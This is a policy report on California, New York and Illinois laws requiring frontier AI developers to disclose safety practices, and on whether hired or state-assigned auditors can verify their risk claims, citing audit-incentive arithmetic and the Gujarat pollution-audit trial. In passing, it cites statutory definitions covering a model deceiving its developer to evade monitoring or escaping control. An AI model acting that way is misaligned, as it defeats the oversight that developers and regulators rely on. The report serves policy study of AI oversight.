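# State AI regulators and the outside organisations that verify developers' risk claims

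## What developers file with the states, and who checks it

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require the developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose their safety practices. The laws don't set a level of safety that a model must reach or require an official to approve a model before its release. A developer must write, publish and follow its own rules for handling catastrophic risk, describe what its tests found, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. These disclosures contain a growing number of risk claims, which are statements by a developer about what a model can do, how dangerous that is, or how well its safeguards work. A state agency may have no way of telling whether a claim is true, so legislators have taken an interest in outside verifiers, which are organisations independent of both developer and regulator that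 check developers' claims.

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a bill modelled on the other two, Capitol News Illinois reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three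 laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will deploy their models in those states and everywhere else.

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

### Whom the laws cover

The three legislatures use nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

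The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

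### The documents

The main document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statutes list ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the use of third parties to assess risk. The statutes do not set the thresholds. A developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also follow its framework, and can be penalised if it does not.

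Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators took part. Under this wording, a developer that used no such evaluators could simply say so. Unlike the other states' laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

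Developers also send two other kinds of report directly to the state. Large developers send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, since a company may use a powerful model internally long before it sells access. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents, which include theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed, so incident reports are a poor early test of whether a developer's reassurances were true. For example, a theft of model weights that had not yet led to death or injury would not by itself trigger a report.

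New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement with the developer's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts. News reports often call this step "registration", but that word is better kept for the listing of auditors.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
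| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe that an incident occurred |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets, with updates as agreed with the agency |
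| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Illinois Act sets no later start date for transparency reports or incident reports, so these requirements appear to take effect with the Act in 2027, a year before the requirement for frameworks.

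### Who reads them

Under the three statutes, developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites but do not have to send them to the agency. They do send the agency internal-use summaries and incident reports, which are exempt from public-records law. So outside scientists who might spot a weak claim see only the published documents, while the officials who get the confidential material receive a summary that the developer wrote.

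State officials have limited duties once they receive these filings. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, must review the incident reports developers send and, from 2027, produce an anonymised annual report on them. It does not have to review the internal-use summaries, and it has no power to test a model or demand the results behind a summary. The other two states also require officials to review incident reports, but not summaries, and give them neither power.

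New York has done the most to build its own capacity. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives developers' incident reports and quarterly summaries, as well as reports of suspected incidents from the public, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The appointee, Mark Gilman, was general counsel at a company that sells AI security and compliance products, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The same article puts the state budget for the whole effort, including computer systems, at $10.4 million, though this figure is second-hand. The governor's office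 has not given a final headcount. Funding could change because New York may charge large developers for the cost of running the law. Illinois may do the same, but California's Act has no such fee.

In November 2026 New York's Attorney General announced a unit for AI enforcement, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. That month Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems, saying the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". More than 80 scientists will contribute, using the state's shared computing facility, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists among their questions whether people can manipulate the systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results. The centre will also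 help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre adds real expertise, but Engadget notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists can presumably question released models as customers can, but they have no right to unreleased models or to developers' own test records.

### Proving that a statement is false

A large frontier developer might release a model and write in its transparency report, "Our model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons." All three laws give developers reason to make this kind of claim, because help with such weapons comes first in their lists of catastrophic dangers.

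Each of the three statutes forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. All three statutes exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban covers smaller developers too, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only against a large developer.

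An Attorney General who doubted the sentence would first have to settle what "expert-level" help means, because none of the statutes defines it. Someone with the relevant expertise in biology would then have to question the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and judge whether its answers would help an attacker more than textbooks and the internet already do. The comparison is necessary because the statutes exclude public information. But the developer holds the model, the test logs and the full report. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, and public safety will often be a good reason to redact tests on biological weapons. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but neither California's Act nor New York's requires it to give that text to the state. An Attorney General can generally demand documents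 under other laws, but needs some ground for suspicion first, and the documents show only the tests that the developer chose to run.

The good-faith exception makes the job harder still. A developer that ran one weak test, found nothing and believed the result can argue that it was honest. Honesty alone is not enough, because the developer must also have been reasonable. But to decide what was reasonable, a court needs to know what a competent tester would have tried and found, and no such test was run.

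Whistleblowers fill part of the gap. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Both states also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The amended New York Act has no such section. These protections can help employees reveal that a company hid a bad result, but employees can't reveal the result of a test the company never ran.

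The penalty is also unlikely to make up for poor detection. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. If an Attorney General proved one false statement in ten, the expected fine for a first offence would be at most $100,000. Damage to a company's reputation might deter it more, but that also depends on someone discovering the false statement.

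### Three claims in one sentence

The invented sentence is also ambiguous. It could be a claim about *capability*, that the model lacks the knowledge to help a weapon-maker, whatever the request and however it is worded. Or it could be a claim about *safeguards*, that the model has the knowledge but refuses to share it, or a filter blocks the answer. Because the laws require a large developer to assess risk in the way its framework describes, readers will also take the sentence as a claim about *compliance*, that the developer ran the tests it had promised before writing it.

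Claims about capability, safeguards and compliance need different checks. To test a capability claim, someone has to try to draw the dangerous knowledge out of the model, ideally with the refusals removed. To test a safeguard claim, someone has to attack the refusals and filters as a determined user would. Checking a compliance claim requires records and interviews, and the checker may never use the model. One claim can be true when another is false. For example, if a developer's framework prescribes a test too easy to find anything, the developer can truthfully claim to have followed the framework, but its capability claim may be false. Because developers can be penalised for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious developer also has some reason to keep the promises in them vague.

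Advocates who helped shape the Illinois law want later versions to bring in experts who can judge whether a model is ready for release, not just whether the company followed its plan, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*.

### Evaluations, audits, and the dispute over New York

An *evaluation* is a test of a model or its safeguards. An *audit* is a structured check of an organisation's conduct, controls or statements against stated criteria, and it ends in a signed report. Evaluations suit claims about capability and safeguards, while audits suit claims about compliance, though an auditor may commission or repeat an evaluation. *Registration* puts a verifier on a public list. It is required before the verifier may sell audits, but it is little evidence of its competence. *Accreditation* is a formal finding, by a state or a body the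 state recognises, that the verifier is competent and independent.

From 2028, Illinois requires developers to hire a firm to audit them every year. California's frontier Act does not require an audit, though other California legislation addresses a register of AI auditors and state-designated verifiers.

New York does not require developers to get an independent audit, although PYMNTS reported that the state requires a single one once a developer grows large enough to fall under the law. The Paypers, comparing the three states, lists an external audit requirement only for Illinois, and the National Law Review lists no audit among the New York duties. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies as the amending measure, repeals the earlier article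 and replaces it with one that contains no audit requirement. The new article mentions third parties only where it requires developers to describe their use of them.

The confusion probably began with the repealed version. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* summarises that earlier text, which required an annual independent audit and gave the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety documents. The rewrite dropped both requirements. (The PYMNTS article also misstates the Illinois damage threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion.) DIGIT does have the power to make rules, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps use that power to require developers to submit their frameworks, which the Act gives as an example. An audit duty would be much harder to justify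 under that power.

### Six design questions

A law that only requires a developer to "get an audit" leaves most of the important choices open. The answers to six questions determine whether an outsider's assessment of the biological-weapons filing would have any value.

1. Who admits the verifier? The state may let anyone sell the service, ask only for registration, or insist on accreditation.
2. Who chooses it? A developer free to pick its own verifier can shop for a gentle one, which it cannot do if the state assigns the job.
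3. Who pays it? The money may come from the developer directly, from a common fund that all developers pay into, or from the public budget.
4. What may it see? A verifier with only the published report can check whether the developer followed its paperwork; to check the sentence about weapons it needs the model, and probably a version without safeguards.
5. Who receives its findings? They may stop at the developer, reach the agency in full, or reach the public with passages blacked out.
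6. What legal effect do they have? A bad finding might lead to nothing, to a penalty or to a halt in deployment, and a good one might earn the developer a safe harbour, meaning protection from some liability.

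## Why a regulator might rely on outside verifiers

A state that can't check a developer's risk claims could hire its own testers, or it could rely on outside verifiers. Legal scholars developed much of the case for outside verifiers before frontier AI existed, in fields such as food safety and pollution, where agencies had too few inspectors. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected about 115,000 of 9.1 million imported food shipments, just over 1%, according to McAllister's *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (2012).

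McAllister recommends a system in which a regulated company must hire a private verifier to give the agency an expert opinion on whether the company's filing is accurate and shows that it is obeying the law. The state, or a body it approves, accredits the verifiers, and the state keeps the power to punish. California was already regulating greenhouse gases this way, requiring an accredited verifier to confirm that a company's emissions report followed the rules and contained no material misstatement, with the threshold at 5%. Biological weapons risk has no unit of measurement like tonnes of carbon dioxide, so someone verifying an AI developer's claims about it would have to rely much more on judgement.

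### Why disclosure may not be enough

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published three months before Governor Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law, favours a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know their models best and should disclose what they know, but someone independent should be able to confirm it.

The argument for outside verifiers rests partly on the history of the oil industry. By the late 1960s, research for the American Petroleum Institute had linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and Exxon's scientists later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the industry stressed uncertainty in public. *The California Report* concludes that independent risk assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed. This example is weaker than it looks, because academic scientists were already reaching the same findings as the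 companies, and governments were still slow to act on that independent assessment. The case for outside checks may be stronger for frontier AI than it was for oil, since anyone can measure carbon dioxide but only the developer has an unreleased model.

The other part of the argument is that developers don't fully understand their own models, so even an honest disclosure leaves out whatever they failed to look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* claims that thousands of third parties are willing to test models, that they have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and that they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. This describes independent researchers with open access to a model, but an audit firm that the developer hires has a limited staff and a contract with the company. McAllister, by contrast, uses "third party" to mean a verifier that the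 regulated company pays. So the Report's case for third parties does not automatically support a law that makes developers hire auditors.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, would give private bodies a larger role. They first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two problems. Legislatures and agencies can't turn general aims into technical requirements fast enough, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk or unfairness the public should accept, which Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit.

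Their solution works in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome that it wants, either as a number or as a principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. It requires every company in the field to buy the services of one of them.
4. It keeps checking the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any private regulator that falls short.

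Private regulators compete on cost and efficiency because companies can switch between them. They are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because their licence sets the level of protection. Private regulators can also write rules and collect fines, so they would do much more than verify. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a variant in which developers under a licensed body would also get a safe harbour from some liability, which the body could take away if they broke its rules.

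Under SB 813, a new California law that drew on these ideas, the state sets outcomes and accredited experts verify them, according to a letter of support from Deb (2026) of the philanthropic group Omidyar Network. In September 2026, Hadfield became one of four outside advisers to Newsom on AI oversight. They will consider proposals that include placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

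The theory works best when the government can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, it can count the accidents under each private regulator and drop the worst regulator. Nobody can do this with biological weapons, because the outcome that matters is an attack that has never happened, and the state can learn almost nothing about which verifier is good from another year without one.

For this case, Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government appoint an expert group to license red-teaming firms, which attack models to find their weaknesses. A firm would have to show that its work gives high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not help non-state groups make certain toxins. The experts would define "high confidence" and refine the definition over time. That seems workable, but the experts would be judging the quality of test methods rather than measuring results.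 The state would therefore still need people as skilled as the ones it is trying to avoid hiring, though fewer of them.

### What a state hopes to gain

Supporters claim six main benefits for outside verifiers, and some of them hold up better than others.

**Expertise.** Agencies struggle to compete with AI companies for technical staff. A verifier can spread the cost of a specialist team over several developers, so a toxicologist who would be idle most of the year in one state's agency could be busy all year at a testing firm. Hadfield and Clark also expect a legal requirement to attract investors, who would pay for better tests than a public agency would invent. This is a prediction, and it would take time to come true. The people who could staff a new verifier mostly work for developers or for the few existing evaluators. That is why Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier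 AI Auditing*, want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. (Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models.)

**Speed.** An agency may need months of formal rulemaking to change a test written into a regulation, whereas a verifier can change its test the week a new attack appears. Speed matters because a developer can alter a model or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and that automated monitoring run between deeper reviews. Annual audits like those Illinois will require provide little of this benefit.

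Because the three frontier laws use nearly the same definitions, one good test of a model could support its developer's statements in all three states. Hadfield and Clark describe a similar arrangement between countries, in which seven private regulators check facial recognition by different methods, each country licenses the ones it trusts, and a company picks one licensed in all the markets it wants. Sharing a test would save duplicate work only if states accepted each other's verifiers, and so far only Illinois requires an audit. There is also a risk that a shared verifier would miss a danger for every state at once.

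**Deterrence.** A developer is less likely to make a false claim if it expects someone to test it. Some evidence comes from tax research reviewed in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). People are far more likely to comply when banks and employers report their income to the tax authority than when they report it themselves, according to that research. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank reports a number it already has and doesn't lose a customer by reporting it correctly.

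The fines in the frontier laws are also too small to deter developers much on their own. Even if a verifier exposed half of all false statements, the expected fine for a first false statement would be at most $500,000. Most of the deterrence would have to come from other consequences, such as bad publicity or a delayed release. A weak audit could even reduce deterrence, because a clean report from an accredited verifier would help a developer claim the good-faith exception.

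**Trade secrets.** A verifier can examine confidential material at the developer's offices, under a non-disclosure agreement, and give the state only its conclusions, so hackers can't steal the secrets from the state. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and security testers on similar terms. This benefit is limited, however. *The California Report* argues that developers could give commercial secrets to the government at little risk if its information security were good, and the frontier laws already exempt confidential filings from public-records requests. Secrets can also leak from a verifier, which may work for the developer's competitors. If the state sees only the verifier's conclusions, it can't tell whether the evidence supports them.

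**Credibility.** Buyers, investors and insurers want to know whether a developer's safeguards work, but they can't inspect the models themselves. A verifier they trust could help a careful developer win customers or get cheaper insurance. One hope in *The California Report* is that public, verified assessments would lead to a "race to the top", because companies with poor practices would stand out. Another is that careful companies would face less risk in court. These effects depend on the findings reaching the public and the court, respectively.

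*Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) describes reliable private certifiers in fire safety and kosher food, two areas where political opposition and lack of money had held back government regulators. But someone who keeps kosher wants a strict certifier, while a business that buys an AI model mainly wants it to work. The victims of a biological attack aided by the model would mostly be strangers to both the buyer and the developer, so customers have less reason to insist on strict testing for catastrophic risks than for ordinary faults. The state therefore can't rely on customers to reward good verifiers.

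### Verifiers that depend on their clients

The main objection to hired verifiers is that they depend on the companies they check. Toffel (2017) explains in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* that commercial monitors have reasons to play down problems, both to keep their clients and to sell them other services. Competition can make this worse. If a developer can choose between five accredited firms, and is unlikely to damage its reputation by choosing the most lenient, that firm will win business.

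Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be no better than a company's check of its own work if the company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may examine, and if little happens after the audit. They propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay it, and that an oversight board discipline bad auditors. A randomised trial among factories in Gujarat, India, supports paying auditors from a common pool.

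Their survey of existing schemes suggests that it would be unusual for a regulator to assign private auditors. None of the ten kinds of third-party audit it covers in the United States, from organic food to nursing homes, works this way. In six of them, the company chooses and pays a private auditor, who must be accredited. In the other four, the regulator is in charge and public inspectors do the work. Having the regulator assign private auditors would combine private expertise with independence from the client.

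Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They reply that the government can take away licences, that competitors have a reason to expose each other's cheating, and that it is easier to watch five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. Their last point doesn't apply to frontier AI, which has so few large developers that there might be as many verifiers to watch. Hadfield and Clark also admit that two or three companies are too few to sustain a competitive market of regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and must be able to survive losing one.

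### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows why licences and fines may not be enough. An auditor finds that a developer's claim about biological weapons is false. The auditor expects to earn $10 million in future fees from this developer and will lose them all if it reports the problem. If it passes the claim, it has a 5% chance of being found out and losing $40 million in penalties and other business.

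The false pass has an expected cost of 5% of $40 million, or $2 million. It protects $10 million in fees. Leniency is therefore worth $8 million to the auditor, even though the penalty is four times as large as the fees. In general, a false pass pays whenever

F > p × L

where F is the income that an honest report would cost the auditor, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss if that happens. The state can reduce F or increase p or L.

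| Who chooses the auditor | Chance of being caught | Fees at stake | Expected loss from a false pass | Net gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5% | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Developer | 25% | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Developer | 40% | $10 million | $16 million | −$6 million |
| State | 5% | $0 | $2 million | −$2 million |
| State | 25% | $0 | $10 million | −$10 million |

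If the state assigns the auditor, the developer can't punish an honest report by going elsewhere, so F falls to zero. Even if a lenient auditor has only a 5% chance of being caught, it now does $2 million better by reporting honestly. But an auditor that hoped to sell the developer more than $2 million of consulting would again profit from leniency, so assignment works only if the state also restricts other business between them.

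The state could instead leave the choice to the developer and repeat more of the auditor's tests (a back-check). To deter false passes, it would need to raise the chance of catching one from 5% to more than 25%. The number of audits it must repeat depends on the skill of its own testers. If a repeat exposes 80% of false passes, repeating just over a quarter of the audits is enough. If it exposes half, the state must repeat about 42%. If it exposes only one in five, even repeating every audit raises the chance to only 24%, which is still too low to deter false passes.

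A larger penalty could work in theory, but with a 5% chance of being caught, the loss would have to exceed $200 million. A small testing firm or a non-profit doesn't have that much to lose, so the penalty would threaten it with little more than bankruptcy.

The example assumes that the developer will certainly drop an honest auditor. If the chance were only 20%, an honest auditor's expected loss of fees would be $2 million, and it would have nothing to gain by lying. Professional pride and personal ethics also keep many auditors honest even when lying would be profitable. However, the example leaves out laziness. Suppose that a thorough test costs the auditor $3 million more than a superficial one, which would miss the problem. An assigned auditor on a fixed fee would save $3 million by running the superficial test and risk only $2 million. Assignment removes the auditor's incentive to please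 the developer but gives it no reason to work hard, whereas back-checks help with both problems.

One drawback of having a state assign auditors is that, if it keeps moving them between companies, it loses some of what they have learned about each company's systems. The state also need not assign them itself. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American watchdog group POGO, lists a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurance company as bodies that could assign financial auditors. An insurer that would have to pay for an AI disaster might choose a strict auditor to limit its own losses, though this incentive probably extends only up to the limit of its policy.

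### Who answers for a wrong result

Outside verifiers can also make it harder to say who is responsible. After a disaster, the developer could point to its clean audit, the verifier could blame the information the developer supplied, and the agency could say that the verifier was accredited. Mendelson observes in *Supervising Outsourcing* that private verifiers may also end up making policy without anyone having decided that they should. For example, a verifier that decided how much help with a weapon counts as "expert-level" would be partly deciding what the frontier laws mean.

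McAllister replies that the state should also regulate the verifiers, with rules about who can be one, how companies select them and how they do the work. The federal food safety law of 2011 has such rules for auditors of imported food. These auditors must tell the Food and Drug Administration immediately if they find a serious risk to public health, and they lose their accreditation if they certify food that causes an outbreak of illness. A duty to report serious dangers would suit AI well, but the accreditation rule would not, because a state would not want to wait for a catastrophe to learn which verifiers were incompetent.

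McAllister suggests that companies may speak more openly to a private verifier than to an inspector who can punish them, and may correct their mistakes sooner. But they would presumably be more guarded with a verifier that had to report everything to the state. One compromise is to let the developer correct errors in its filing but require the verifier to tell the agency about every serious problem it found, including those the developer has fixed.

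### Building the state's own capacity

A regulator could instead spend the money on public testers. A state laboratory doesn't need to keep developers as clients, and its staff can learn from every case, whereas officials who only receive verifiers' reports may never learn to recognise a bad one. Hadfield and Clark accept much of this argument. They think private regulators would reduce the government's need for technical experts but not remove it, and they largely blame poor public oversight for the failures of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis and of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification.

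State laboratories have their own weaknesses. Legislators can cut their budgets, companies can lobby them, and public testers often depend on industry for information. They can also overlook problems. Raji and colleagues note that NIST, the federal standards institute, tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how its accuracy differed between demographic groups. It had the technical ability to do so, but started only after outside researchers working without a contract had made the problem a priority and published an audit called Gender Shades.

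Cost and duplication are also reasons not to leave verification entirely to public bodies. Even New York's new office has only just begun to hire. If three states each built a laboratory that could test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, they would compete for the same few specialists and repeat much of each other's work. *The California Report* suggests that states could use the testing facilities of federal AI bodies instead. This would be cheaper but would leave the states dependent on federal priorities.

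A regulator can rely on outside verifiers and still check their work, because checking a verifier takes fewer people than replacing it. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke verifiers' accreditation under government-approved standards. A state could also keep a small technical team, perhaps shared with other states, to read the full audit reports and repeat some of the tests. Because there are so few large developers, the team might be able to repeat the most important tests in every audit. It would need the same access to the model as the verifier, and staff who could find what the verifier had missed.

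## What experiments and inspection data show about hired auditors

If auditors respond to incentives as the theory predicts, assigning them and repeating part of their work should each make them more honest. Economists tested the two remedies together in a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Two studies of inspection records cover far more inspections but give weaker evidence of cause and effect. One examined car emissions tests in New York State, and the other examined factory audits in 66 countries.

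### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a scheme requiring plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards that an AI law could plausibly include. Each audit team needed four technically qualified members and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor whose reports were inaccurate.

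*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not produce reliable audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, partly because the regulator was not following up on them.

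The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The new system ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a full audit and a small profit.
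3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings in unannounced visits. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year only, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

The researchers measured accuracy by taking the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, dividing it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings (a measure of how widely they vary), and averaging the results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

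The back-checks also let the researchers judge how accurate the auditors' readings were. The colleges that did the back-checks used the same methods as the auditors, at the same points in the plant, and under the scheme's rules they would never compete for these clients. At the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the ordinary plants, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen.

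The ordinary audits were largely false. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
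| Back-check particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passes in audits over passes in back-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. A mismatch between an audit and its back-check can be honest, because pollution varies from day to day and the typical back-check came ten days after the audit. But honest variation would make auditors' readings too high about as often as too low, and under the ordinary system they were too low on average.

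Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported a passing result 18 percentage points less often under the new system, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest firms. The estimated improvement is also sizeable when the same firms' readings are compared with back-checks, but there are fewer readings to compare, and chance could explain it.

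### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

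Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Better audits therefore changed behaviour where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Because the fines in the frontier laws are small, an accurate audit of an AI developer might change very little by itself.

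The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300. Around 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year, although the main results held when the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't. The trial lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors in a longer scheme.

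### Which part of the package worked

The trial had too few plants to test the parts of the package separately, so it compared the whole package with the ordinary system and can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If the state raised auditors' pay without checking their work, auditors could pocket the extra money. If it added back-checks but let plants keep choosing their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. If it assigned auditors but set their fees too low, they couldn't afford to take the measurements. This argument is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

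The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under the system declined during 2009, presumably because plants became cleaner, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began. The ordinary plants showed no such jump. Accuracy pay is the obvious explanation, but the researchers also drew new auditor assignments at the start of the year and used the first year's readings to show auditors how the scoring worked. Auditors may have become more careful because they had seen their scores.

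There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy, since auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants after their work at one had recently received a surprise back-check. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain the main result, because a firm working under both systems would have had the extra money in both.

A state that adopted only one part of the package, such as a central fund to pay auditors, therefore couldn't expect false reports to fall by 80%.

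### Car inspections in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the private garages that New York State licenses to test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state set the price, about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, but drivers chose the garage. Most garages also sold repairs, so passing a customer's car could bring in years of other work. The study found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

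One study covered 28 million car tests at 11,423 licensed facilities between 2007 and 2010. There were no back-checks, so leniency was inferred from facilities passing more cars than expected, given each car's make, model, age, mileage and area. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this amounts to about one in every 100 failures turning into a pass. Over four years, that adds up to roughly 39,000 extra passes. The first competitor seems to matter most, with an effect about three times the average.

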